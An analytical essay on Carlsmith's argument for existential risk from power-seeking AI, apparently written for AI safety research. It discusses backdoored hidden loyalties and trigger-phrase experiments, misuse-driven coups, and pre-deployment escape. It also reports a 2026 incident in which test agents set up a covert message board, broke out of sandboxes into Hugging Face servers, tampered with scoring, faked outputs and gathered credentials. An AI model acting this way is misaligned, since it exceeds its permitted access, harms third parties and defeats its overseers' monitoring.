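An executive at an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to him, and governments and armies could later deploy them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider such loyalties especially dangerous because they might be hard to detect. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, so the executive would need to succeed only once.

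When the systems seize power for him, they do exactly what he intended, but their objectives are badly wrong from the point of view of everyone else at the company, who would have forbidden it. On the literal reading of "designers", whether the case is misuse or misalignment depends on whether he or the company is the designer, and Carlsmith provides no rule for designers whose intentions conflict. It would be odd if the answer depended on how many colleagues were in on the plot. If the intentions of whoever directs the system count, the case is misuse however many people knew.

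The method could also matter on the literal reading. Carlsmith defines alignment by how a system responds to inputs, meaning information that reaches it through the channels its designers intended. Directly changing a neural network's weights is not an input. He compares this to a soldier's loyalty, which doesn't have to withstand arbitrary brain surgery. If the executive retrains a finished system, the original may have been practically PS-aligned, and he has made a different system. If he slips examples into the company's training data, there was never an aligned original, although the resulting system might behave identically in both cases.

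Premise 3 makes this case harder to classify. Building a hidden loyalty into a system requires considerable control over its objectives, so the plan is most likely to work if alignment methods are good. But if they are good enough that practically PS-aligned systems aren't much harder to build, premise 3 is false and the six premises don't cover the coup on either reading. The coup then falls in the narrow remainder on the literal reading, and only in the broad remainder on the other.

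If alignment methods are poor, the executive may fail in the same way as an honest developer and end up with a system that is loyal to nobody. In a variant of their experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions almost only when the phrase was present, so someone who tested it without the phrase would have had little reason to suspect it. This shows that training can hide bad behavior, and that the hidden behavior can extend beyond what the trainer intended. An executive who trains a system to obey him on a secret command might therefore get one that responds to the command by acting against everyone, including him.

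Even a successful hidden loyalty could persist after the insider loses control of the systems. If the executive is arrested or dies, they might go on taking power in his name. If he never thought about this possibility, as in Carlsmith's asteroid example, there may be no answer to whether he intended it. If he would have wanted the systems to stop, their later power-seeking is misaligned on both readings.

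### A misaligned system with willing helpers

People can also join a takeover that an AI system started. Carlsmith counts getting humans to do things for it as one way a system can seek power. A misaligned system might pay its helpers, persuade them that its cause is just, or promise them positions after the takeover. The helpers intend to help, but they don't direct the system, so its power-seeking is still unintended. The premises can therefore cover a catastrophe in which willing humans carry out every physical step.

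A takeover that combines misuse with misalignment could be very hard to distinguish from an ordinary coup while it is happening. For example, a general might think an AI system is helping him take over the country, while the system is using him to get control of the army. For months, the same actions could serve both goals. The conflict would appear only when the general gave an order that got in the system's way, and by then he might be unable to enforce it. An investigator who found the general's plans would probably record the case as misuse.

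The reverse mistake is also possible, because a group that used obedient AI to seize power could claim to have lost control of the AI to avoid blame or discourage resistance.

*AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* also describes attacks that resemble misuse but have no malicious human behind them. A model trained to imitate people may start acting like an angry or villainous person, then hack computers, blackmail people or talk them into terrorism. The people it manipulates may be as dangerous as any who started with bad intentions. But a company that looks only for malicious users would miss the source of the problem, because the person who provoked the model might just have been curious.

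### Misuse that weakens the response

Misuse can make a takeover easier long before any misaligned system attempts one. In one of Martin's scenarios, hackers backed by a rogue state release a computer virus against another country's financial system. The virus spreads around the world by exploiting weaknesses in AI systems built on language models, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and essential services. In another scenario, companies rush unreliable AI into medicine, social work and diplomacy. Misinformation and unrest then slow governments so much that they can hardly prevent the spread of advanced AI.

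Neither disaster has to end humanity's prospects. But Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 depends heavily on how well the world responds after misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. A government already dealing with economic collapse would probably respond worse. If a misaligned system then takes over, all six premises can be true, whatever the people behind the earlier attack intended.

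One reviewer Open Philanthropy asked to comment on the report, an anonymous academic computer scientist, objected that its framing neglects the correlation between existential catastrophes from misuse and those from misalignment. The multiplication is still valid because each premise's probability should already be an average over futures with and without serious misuse. But it would be a mistake to estimate premise 5 while imagining only a world in which people have not misused AI.

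Suppose that, given the first four premises, there is a 25% chance of misuse serious enough to damage the world's ability to respond. Suppose also that premise 5 has a probability of 60% with such misuse and about 33% without it. Its overall probability is then 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 33.3% = 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figure. Someone who forgot about misuse would use 33% instead, and the product of the six probabilities would be 4.3% rather than 5.1%.

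The correlation can also lower the estimate. The same reviewer suggested that human misuse might cause warning shots and the corrections that follow them, and put the overall risk below 0.001%. If an AI-enabled attack frightened governments into securing and monitoring advanced systems, premise 5 might have a probability of 20% in the futures with serious misuse. Its average would then be 30%, and the product would fall to about 3.9%.

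Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether measures against misuse also work against misalignment. Better security at AI companies would make it harder for thieves to steal a model and for the model to escape. But *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* warns that society might respond to signs of one problem without fixing the other. For example, identity checks on customers might stop terrorists but do nothing about a misaligned system in a company's own research department. Some responses could also create new dangers. In one of Martin's scenarios, governments introduce surveillance that they need to stop rogue users of AI, then gradually extend it until it supports a totalitarian state.

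Progress on alignment could make takeover by a misaligned system less likely but also give malicious people more dependable tools. Companies can also use alignment techniques to train models that refuse harmful requests, so the overall effect on misuse is unclear.

### Adding separate estimates

Many discussions treat misuse and loss of control as separate risks. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes a British parliamentary committee's version of the distinction. Misuse occurs when AI helps a bad actor, for example in a biological or cyber attack. Loss of control involves advanced systems that "we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". The case of a terrorist whose AI system starts acting against him arguably fits neither description, because the system helps him only briefly and he never wanted it to share our values.

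Other definitions of misuse and misalignment overlap. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts reckless deployment without adequate safeguards as misuse, while Carlsmith treats power-seeking by a recklessly deployed system as unintended. If such a system destroys humanity's future, estimates of misuse risk and misalignment risk could both include the catastrophe.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the true probabilities of existential catastrophe are as follows.

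| Cause of the catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|
| Misalignment without misuse | 3% |
| Misuse without misalignment | 2% |
| Both together | 1% |
| Total | 6% |

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 3% from misalignment alone, 2% from misuse alone, and 1% from the two combined. A researcher who counts every catastrophe involving misalignment gets 4%, and one who counts every catastrophe involving misuse gets 3%. Adding these estimates gives 7%, which counts the joint cases twice. If both researchers exclude the joint cases, their estimates add up to 5%, which omits those cases. The correct total is 4% + 3% − 1% = 6%, which counts them once.

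Few people publish an estimate of the overlap. Without one, inclusive estimates of 4% and 3% imply only that the total is between 4%, if every misuse catastrophe also involves misalignment, and 7%, if none does. The mixed cases described above make the upper end less likely, but they aren't enough to determine where in the range the total lies.

Existing estimates can also miss cases that combine misuse and misalignment. Martin ignores catastrophes in which AI clearly and directly works against its operators' decisions, so that analysis leaves out the criminal group's runaway system. An estimate of misalignment risk that excludes every scenario involving criminals would leave it out too. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* argued that a narrow definition of misalignment moves some risks into another category and may give readers a false sense of security.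 The commenter suggested that anyone who estimates one kind of risk also estimate all AI-related existential risk. Estimating that total doesn't require deciding whether the criminals or their system caused the catastrophe.

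## Systems that cause harm without clearly being deployed

Premise 4 applies only to deployed APS systems. A product that a company has launched is clearly deployed. It is less clear whether a model counts as deployed if it breaks out of a test, if its developer uses it but never sells it, if someone steals it, or if people give it slightly more access every month. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into another company's computers.

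### Deployment as a single point

Carlsmith counts a system as deployed when it has real-world influence, including influence through people who follow its instructions. He admits that a system may move out of testing gradually, through many decisions that each give it a little more influence. His example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI opened first to a few people and then to more, through an interface the company still controlled. The boundary is even less clear for a system that keeps learning while in use, because its training never ends. For simplicity, he still treats deployment as a discrete point, like the day a product ships.

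This lets him separate failures before deployment from failures after it. Other things equal, he prefers the earlier failures, because developers can usually control a system better in the laboratory and it can do less harm there. But a capable system might break out of its training environment and gain real-world power without anyone choosing to deploy it. He calls this unintentional deployment.

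If an escaped system counts as deployed, it can satisfy premise 4. But it can't satisfy premise 3 in the same way, because that premise is about misaligned systems that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy". If every misaligned system that developers build behaves so badly in tests that nobody would consider using it, premise 3 is false, however hard alignment is. One of those systems could still escape during testing, do a trillion dollars of damage and go on to disempower humanity, and the product of the premises' probabilities would leave this catastrophe out.

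Eli Lifland, who put the risk at 30%, raised this problem in a review that Carlsmith added in October 2022 to his collection *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Carlsmith concedes the point in footnote 176 but mentions only escapes by systems that are unattractive to deploy, which suggests that he thinks the premises do cover an attractive system that escapes before its planned release.

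Carlsmith gives premise 3 only 40% because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many alignment problems before deployment, unless systems successfully deceive their developers. But testing can reveal a problem only after someone has built the system and started running it. If tests work well enough to make premise 3 false, developers may be handling misaligned systems regularly, so the gap matters more than it may seem to. Carlsmith finds the safety record of high-security biological laboratories, nuclear power plants and nuclear weapons facilities "very far from comforting".

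Developers who know that a system is dangerous would presumably guard it more carefully or delete it. So the danger of escape may be greatest while they are still finding out what the system can do.

### Four routes to influence

In each of the following cases, a misaligned APS system seeks power and causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. In these cases, aligned systems are also much harder to build than misaligned ones, so premise 3 depends only on whether misaligned systems look attractive enough to deploy.

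**Escape during training or testing.** Premise 2 is true if companies are building APS systems because they expect to profit from them. Carlsmith's introduction words the premise in terms of incentives to build and deploy APS systems, while his chapter on probabilities refers only to incentives to build them. If governments banned deployment but allowed research, the second version could be true while the first was false.

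Premise 3 is true even if the escaped system looked terrible, as long as a rival company has a misaligned system that looks good enough to sell. In that case, premise 4 is true if an escape counts as deployment and false if deployment requires someone to decide to deploy the system.

A company might use a system only internally, letting it design new AI models and manage the computers that train them. The system could have enormous influence on the next generation of AI, so it counts as deployed under Carlsmith's definition. The company also found it attractive enough to use, even if it would have been too unreliable to sell, so premises 3 and 4 can both be true. The case is less clear if the system only writes code that engineers check line by line.

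Not everyone uses the word "deployment" this way. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, a critical post about an early safety policy from the AI company Google DeepMind, criticizes the policy for not specifying whether deployment included internal use. This matters, according to the post, because much of the risk may come from AI that a lab uses internally. A reader who takes deployment to mean release to customers would count all catastrophes from internal use among the routes the six-premise argument leaves out, not in the probability obtained by multiplying its premises.

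Suppose a developer finds that a model seeks power in tests and decides not to deploy it, but criminals steal it and run it. The criminals have chosen to use it, so premise 4 can be true without a special category for escapes. Premise 3 is harder to judge because only the criminals find the system attractive. Carlsmith writes that misaligned systems may be tempting "to some at least", so perhaps that is enough. But premise 3 compares how hard different systems are to build, and the criminals haven't built one.

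Theft can also make a safe system dangerous, since a model that never sought power under its developer's supervision might do so on a thief's computer. If the model only does what the thief wants, however, the case is misuse.

A company might widen a system's access in small steps, letting it suggest payments, then make small ones, then large ones, and finally choose suppliers and negotiate contracts. Nobody could say which day it was deployed. The lack of a clear date doesn't matter for premise 4, because a system that controls a company's money is deployed regardless of when the process began.

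The small steps cause more trouble for testing. The system might never seek power while it can spend $100 but do so once it can spend $100 million. A test at the first step would then reveal little about its behavior at the last. The company could still find every step attractive, so premises 3 and 4 can both be true.

The table splits the escape case in two, because the result depends on what other systems are like.

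| Case | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Where the catastrophe counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape, and no misaligned system looks attractive | True | False | Undecided | Narrow remainder |
| Escape, and other misaligned systems look attractive | True | True | Undecided | Product if escape is deployment, otherwise narrow remainder |
| Internal use with real authority | True | True | True | Product |
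| Theft of a model that only thieves want | True | Undecided | True | Product or narrow remainder |
| Access widened in small steps | True | True | True | Product |

The top row is Lifland's case. Deciding that escapes count as deployment wouldn't move it into the product, because premise 3 has already failed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a difficult test of how well AI agents find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computer environments that limit what a program can affect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the harmful activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

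The trouble had begun during training. In May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note for other agents, asking for the file, in a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the service became a message board. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. OpenAI's technical report says that a security alert on June 27 led responders to the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. In early July, OpenAI took the service offline after an outage and rebuilt it, but the leaders of the response didn't understand what the message board meant. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7.

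The next day, agents set up another message board and regained access to the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran code in worker processes on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20 and disclosed its role on July 21.

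Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

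The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described incidents like OpenAI's, in which agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR has also documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Influence before deployment

The research model had real-world influence although nobody had deployed it. This fits Carlsmith's description of unintentional deployment, except that the model itself didn't have to move to other computers. The agents accessed other companies' computers from within tests that OpenAI was running, and OpenAI could still stop those tests once it understood what was happening. A model that had copied itself to computers OpenAI didn't control would have been much harder to stop.

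Carlsmith's reason for preferring failures before deployment didn't hold here. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' capabilities. It later found that, in the same test, its usual setup for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had a monitoring system that read models' reasoning, but it didn't use the system on these tests. It says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

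These are OpenAI's own findings, and the outside investigators' agreement with the company excluded the question of how well its safeguards worked. OpenAI had also improved its monitors with hindsight, so the result may be somewhat flattering. Whatever the exact figures, developers sometimes remove protections to test a system, which may make it more dangerous in the laboratory than in a finished product.

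This creates a second way for premise 3 to be false while a catastrophe still happens. Premise 3 concerns how systems would behave if deployed. Suppose developers can easily build models that never seek power in products with the usual safeguards but do seek power in tests without them. These models are practically PS-aligned in the sense premise 3 requires, so the premise is false, but a single test could still cause a catastrophe.

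The incident is weaker evidence for Lifland's version of the gap. The research model was a prototype that OpenAI didn't plan to release, but it wasn't obviously too dangerous to use, and OpenAI quarantined it only after the break-in. The incident therefore shows that an undeployed system can act in the outside world, but not that a system plainly unattractive to deploy would have the opportunity to do so.

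The message board raises another problem with the definitions. Carlsmith counts only information from intended channels as an input and sets other channels aside as edge cases. In July, one agent hesitated before running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. It is unclear whether this message was an input in Carlsmith's sense. If it wasn't, the agent's response to it doesn't bear on whether the model was practically PS-aligned. Even then, the exclusion wouldn't cover the agents' decision to start the board, which they had to do before any of them could read it.

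### Motive and scale

Carlsmith's list of examples of power-seeking includes both hacking and breaking out of a contained environment. OpenAI didn't intend the behavior and attributes it partly to training that had rewarded cheating, so it is reasonable to call it small-scale misaligned power-seeking. Nothing about it suggests that the agents wanted to rule over people. Greenblatt reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Many had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got those answers.

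The agents may have been unable to find legitimate solutions to many of the tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI now wants to train models to ask for clarification or stop when a task looks impossible.

Early press coverage made the agents seem more innocent than the later records do. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In the reasoning that OpenAI published in August, one agent observed that it was attacking a third party and that this was arguably unauthorized. Other agents refused to take part because they thought it was wrong. Greenblatt found that agents only rarely seemed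 motivated to deceive humans, although more than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately faked outputs. The fakes the investigators saw were tests that were easy for anyone to spot.

The absence of malice is only slightly reassuring, because Carlsmith's argument doesn't require malice. Wanting a high test score can be reason enough to seek power. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles what Carlsmith describes, but the agents did it for a test that lasted days, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI system would pursue power over people for years.

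The damage was also far below the threshold in premise 4. The agents obtained limited private data, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on its products. Even if the cleanup had cost $100 million, it would take 10,000 such incidents to reach a trillion dollars. Future systems could do more damage in one incident, but we can't infer from the events of July how much more, or whether people would fail to contain it.

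They do bear on the 35% chance Carlsmith gives that premise 4 is false, which rests partly on people learning from warning shots. OpenAI describes the break-in as a warning shot, and it delayed major training runs and strengthened its monitoring afterwards. But people inside the company had seen earlier signs in May and June, and the tests continued. One of the outside investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. That is a personal opinion, but the weeks before the attack show that people can notice a warning without understanding it.

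### Two ways to repair the premises

The simplest repair is to widen the definition of deployment to include any route by which a system gains real-world influence. An escape would then count as deployment whether or not anyone wanted to release the system. This would settle the undecided entries for premise 4 in the table and might raise that premise's probability.

Counting unintentional deployment raises the probability of premise 4 only if Carlsmith's 65% leaves it out. He explains the figure mostly in terms of less responsible people choosing to use risky systems, which suggests that he had deliberate deployment in mind. But he defined unintentional deployment earlier in the report, so he may have included it. If he didn't, and it adds two percentage points, premise 4 rises to 67% and the product of the six probabilities rises from 5.1% to 5.3%.

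The wider definition would also make premise 3 somewhat more probable. A test in which a system has real influence would count as deployment, so a system that seeks power only in such tests would no longer be practically PS-aligned if deployed, and aligned systems would be harder to build. But premise 3 would still require misaligned systems to look attractive to deploy. A system can escape without looking attractive, so the product of the premises' probabilities would still leave out Lifland's case.

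The alternative is to replace premises 3 and 4 with premises about influence:

- **New premise 3.** Given 1 and 2, APS systems that seek power in misaligned ways will gain real-world influence, by whatever route.
- **New premise 4.** Given 1, 2 and the new premise 3, this power-seeking will cause more than $1 trillion of damage.

These revised premises cover every scenario that satisfies the original ones, as well as the escape of a system that nobody wanted to use. The revision changes the probabilities of both premises 3 and 4. On Carlsmith's figures, the original versions have a joint probability of 0.40 × 0.65 = 26%, given premises 1 and 2. Suppose that when the original premise 3 is false, there is a 3% chance that a misaligned system gains influence anyway and does a trillion dollars of damage. This adds 0.60 × 3% = 1.8 percentage points, for a total of 27.8%.

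If the new premise 3 has a probability of 50%, the new premise 4 must have a probability of 27.8 / 50, or about 56%. This is lower than Carlsmith's 65%, even though the total risk is higher, because the new premise 3 also includes systems with too little influence to do much harm. Anyone who rewrote the premises but kept the old 65% would overstate the risk. With premises 5 and 6 unchanged, the product of the six probabilities rises to about 5.5%. The 3% and 50% are invented, so the result only illustrates how the repair works.

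The estimate for premise 5 would probably change as well. In some of the added worlds, most APS systems are aligned and could help people contain the one that escaped, so the chance of permanent disempowerment might be below 40%. In others, alignment is hard and developers have kept their misaligned systems locked up, so people would have less help from aligned AI.

Carlsmith's shorter, three-premise argument doesn't solve the problem, because it keeps the word "deployed" and the requirement that misaligned systems look attractive. Its advantage over the repair with new premises 3 and 4 is that it drops premise 2.

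The new premises have a drawback. The original premise 3 mainly concerns how hard alignment is, so a reader who learns of a better alignment method knows which premise's probability to lower. The new premise 3 combines that difficulty with the choices of every developer, the security of their computers and the skill of thieves, so two people could agree on its probability for different reasons.

But it also makes a reader think about all developers at once, which Lifland wanted. He worried that Carlsmith's premises encourage people to ask how likely a particular system is to take over, when safety requires that no developer deploys such a system. Carlsmith agreed that this was important and that his report could have emphasized it more. The requirement is stricter for escapes, because every developer must also contain the systems it decides not to deploy.

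## Whether overlapping premises count the same evidence twice

Rewriting premises 3 and 4 in terms of influence changed both probabilities, because the two premises share a lot of content. Carlsmith's original premises overlap too, since premise 3 is about systems that would seek power in unintended ways if deployed and premise 4 is about deployed systems that do. He also uses some reasons more than once. If he counted any of them twice, the product of his probabilities could be wrong even for the scenarios it is meant to cover.

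Overlap in meaning does no harm by itself. Suppose someone listed premise 5 twice by mistake. Given the first copy, the second is certain, so it has a probability of 100% and the product stays the same. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, called the chain rule, is exact however much the claims overlap:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Double counting is the mistake of treating one piece of evidence as two independent pieces when assigning probabilities to two premises. The same evidence can properly affect both probabilities, but its effect on the later premise should be the effect it still has once we assume the earlier premise is true.

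### Premises without the conditions

David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) restates Carlsmith's argument as six unconditional claims and mentions the change in a footnote. This works for his purpose of criticizing the reasons for particular premises. He doesn't assign probabilities to the claims there, and if all six are true, the catastrophe still follows. But a reader who gave each claim its own unconditional probability and multiplied them could not rely on the chain rule, which requires each probability to be conditional on the earlier claims being true.

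Counting the same evidence more than once could make the final probability far too low. Later claims in the restatement refer to "such misaligned systems", "this problem" and "such disempowerment", so each can hardly be true unless the earlier ones are. If this dependence is complete, then on Carlsmith's credences the unconditional probabilities of the six claims are the running products given earlier, from 65% for the first claim down to 5.1% for the last. Multiplying these six probabilities gives about 0.0026%, or one in 38,000. The correct answer is 5.1%, because the last claim already requires all the others. The multiplication includes the 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems in all six factors, when it should count only once.

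### A worked example

Someone can write "given 1 to 4" beside a premise and still estimate its probability without taking the condition into account. Suppose premises 1 to 3 are true, and society is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at dealing with dangerous AI.

| Society | Premise 4 | Premise 5, given 4 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Incompetent | 90% | 60% | 54% |

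The probability that both premises are true is the average of the last column, 31%.

Averaging each premise separately and then multiplying gives too low a result. Premise 4 averages 65% and premise 5 averages 40%, which multiply to 26%. But a trillion dollars of damage is evidence that we live in the incompetent society. That society contributes 45 of the 65 percentage points for premise 4, so if premise 4 is true, the probability that we live in it should rise from 50% to 69%. Premise 5 then has a probability of about 48%, and multiplying by 65% gives 31% again.

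The invented averages match Carlsmith's credences in premises 4 and 5. If his 40% were an average he hadn't updated, correcting it would raise his overall estimate from 5.1% to 6.1%. The example doesn't show that he made this mistake, since 40% could equally be his credence after updating.

A reader can also update too much. Before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble, and testing had continued. Suppose a reader considers an incident like this twice as likely if society is incompetent than if it is competent. The probability of incompetence then rises from 50% to 67%, which raises the probability of premise 4 to 73% and of premise 5 to 53%. It is correct for this one incident to raise both.

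If the reader gets to premise 5, remembers the break-in, and doubles the odds of incompetence again, premise 5 rises to 56% without any new evidence.

| How the reader estimates the premises | Premise 4 | Premise 5, given 4 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident, without updating on premise 4 | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Before the incident, correctly | 65% | 47.7% | 31% |
| After the incident, correctly | 73.3% | 52.7% | 38.7% |
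| After the incident, counting it twice | 73.3% | 56% | 41.1% |

Forgetting to update on premise 4 makes the product too low here, and reusing the pessimistic evidence makes it too high. A reader who corrects for one mistake may make the other.

### Warning shots and society's response

Carlsmith's report considers evidence about society's competence mainly when discussing warning shots. He gives premise 4 a 35% chance of being false and premise 5 a 60% chance, in both cases partly because society may respond well.

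Some of the same evidence can legitimately support both Premise 4 and Premise 5, because they concern different responses. Premise 4 depends on how people respond to fairly small failures, such as a system stealing money or breaking out of a test, while Premise 5 depends on how they respond to a trillion-dollar disaster. Carlsmith thinks a frightening enough failure could lead to measures that seem out of the question today, including large-scale bans. As examples of past restraint, he notes that people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons and that nuclear weapons had spread less by 2021 than he would have predicted in 1950.

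But if premise 4 is true, the response to the smaller failures wasn't good enough. A reader who gives premise 5 a low probability because "we will get warning shots and learn from them" is relying on a process that has already failed in the scenario. Carlsmith gives several reasons why learning from warning shots might fail. A company might train a system not to lie and end up with one that tells only the lies nobody can detect. More capable systems might also avoid getting caught, so warnings could become rarer without the danger going away. Each of these problems would also make a late recovery harder.

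Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that if a team notices and fixes problem A, then does the same with B and C, we should expect it to be less likely to prevent problem D before it happens. The team has shown that it can fix problems, but also that it tends to find them only after they occur. This record is reassuring if problem D is small, but much less so if nobody can recover from it.

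A trillion-dollar disaster is evidence that society copes badly, which raises the probability of premise 5, but it also frightens people into acting, which lowers that probability. An estimate needs to include both effects. Carlsmith seems to have considered both, since he stresses the gap between a trillion dollars of damage and total disempowerment but also writes that by this point "things are looking dire". This is some evidence that he conditioned on premise 4, but it doesn't show whether he updated by the right amount.

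Neel Nanda, who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, suggested making the response to warning shots a separate variable. That would help because a reader could first estimate how well society responds, then estimate the probabilities of premises 4 and 5 for each kind of response, as in the example above.

### Incentives to deploy

Incentives matter to three of the premises. Premise 2 is that these incentives are strong, premise 3 requires misaligned systems that look attractive to deploy, and premise 4 requires people to have deployed some of them.

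Carlsmith's chimpanzee thought experiment supports premises 2, 3 and 4. Scientists breed chimpanzees more intelligent than humans, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimpanzees don't care about helping people, but they can design vaccines and military strategies. Their usefulness gives people an incentive to employ them (premise 2). They look worth employing even though they would take power in some situations (premise 3). As more people employ them, they encounter some of those situations (premise 4). Using the story for all three premises doesn't count the same evidence twice, because each premise depends on a different part of it.

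Carlsmith writes that premises 2 and 3 make premise 4 much more likely, since people would then probably be building misaligned systems that are tempting to deploy. His 65% for premise 4 is conditional on those premises and would be too high for someone who hadn't accepted them.

The short version of the argument in his appendix provides a check. It leaves out premise 2, and his credence that alignment is much harder falls from 40% to 35%. Carlsmith explains in a footnote that, without strong incentives, a system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. We can work out what this implies. If strong incentives have a probability of 80%, the credence without them has to be 15%:

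0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 15% = 35%

So Carlsmith adjusted for the relation between the two premises, at least here. Using one version's figure in the other would undo that adjustment. If we put 35% into the six-premise argument, we would count the chance of weak incentives twice, and the product would fall from 5.1% to 4.5%. If we put 40% into the short version, we would leave that chance out, and the product would rise from about 4.6% to 5.2%.

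The last premise of the short version fits the six-premise argument less well. It has a credence of 20%, while premises 4 to 6, which cover the same ground, multiply to 24.7%. Its credence should be somewhat lower than 24.7% because it also applies to worlds with weak incentives, but even if catastrophe were impossible in those worlds, it should be about 22.6%. The short version's total is therefore slightly below that of the six-premise argument.

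The risk of double counting is greater for the incentives that favor safety. Under premise 3, Carlsmith mentions regulation, liability, backlash and the danger to decision-makers themselves as reasons not to deploy doubtful systems. Under premise 4, he again mentions regulation, along with market pressure and people's concern for themselves and others. If premise 3 is true, some misaligned systems look attractive to deploy despite these incentives, so only their remaining force should count against premise 4. That remaining force may be strong, since a company might accept the risk that its system will cheat a few customers and still work hard to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it. Carlsmith doesn't say how much of the 35% comes from this remaining force, so we can't tell whether he counted any of the incentives' effect twice.

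### Deception during testing

A deceptive system could pass its tests by behaving well until people deploy it. This would make premise 3 more likely, because the system would look safer than it is. It would also make premise 4 more likely, because a system that behaves well in order to be deployed probably has some use for the influence that deployment would give it.

The reason premise 3 is true affects how much deception should raise the probability of premise 4. Suppose that half of Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 comes from scenarios with deceptive systems and half from scenarios in which companies are careless or overconfident. Suppose also that premise 4 has a probability of 80% in the deception scenarios and 50% in the others. The average probability of premise 4 given premise 3 is then 65%, and the probability that both premises are true is 26%.

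Now suppose researchers develop a test that would expose half of the deceptive systems, and nobody deploys the systems it exposes. The probability of premise 3 falls from 40% to 30%. The probability of premise 4 also falls, from 65% to 60%, because a smaller share of the remaining scenarios involves deception. The joint probability is now 18%.

The test can't also halve the chance of damage from deceptive systems under premise 4, because the deceptive scenarios that remain are the ones in which the test failed. Cutting that chance from 80% to 40% would lower premise 4 to 47% and the joint probability to 14%. This estimate would be too low because it counts the same optimistic evidence twice. A separate method that catches systems after deployment could justify a further reduction.

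Deception can also move premises 4 and 5 in opposite directions. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system may keep behaving well long after deployment because open power-seeking isn't yet worth the risk. This patience makes a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 less likely. But if the damage does happen, it may start when the systems expect to win, which makes permanent disempowerment more likely. Someone who considers only that deception is dangerous would raise the probability of both premises and miss the first effect.

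The claim that power is useful for almost any objective supports both premise 3 and premise 4. Thorstad observes that arguments for premise 4 rely on this claim directly, while arguments for premise 3 rely on the difficulty of finding useful goals for which power would have no value. A reader who doubts the claim should therefore assign premise 3 a lower probability, but it would be a mistake to apply the same doubt in full to premise 4, because if premise 3 is true, building systems that don't seek power has already turned out to be hard.

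Thorstad also doubts that an AI system that seeks some power would necessarily seek enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, and very few people want to rule the world. This doubt does apply later in the argument, because it is a reason to give premise 5 a lower probability even after accepting premises 3 and 4.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

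Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the whole method of multiplying probabilities across stages is unreliable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* presents his argument, starting with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

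Yudkowsky argues that Silver didn't update enough, because if Trump had already won four times, he would have to be a much stronger candidate than Silver thought. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, from the New England Complex Systems Institute, likewise objects that Silver treated the stages as independent, like six coin tosses. If a dozen candidates each had to win six tosses, their chances would add up to less than 20%, even though somebody has to win the nomination.

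Arbital lists other ways the method can go wrong. People may overlook alternative routes, such as the scenarios that make up the remainder. They also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is 90% likely has to give the six premises about 98% each on average, which can sound overconfident. If they are comfortable giving each premise only 90%, the product is 53%.

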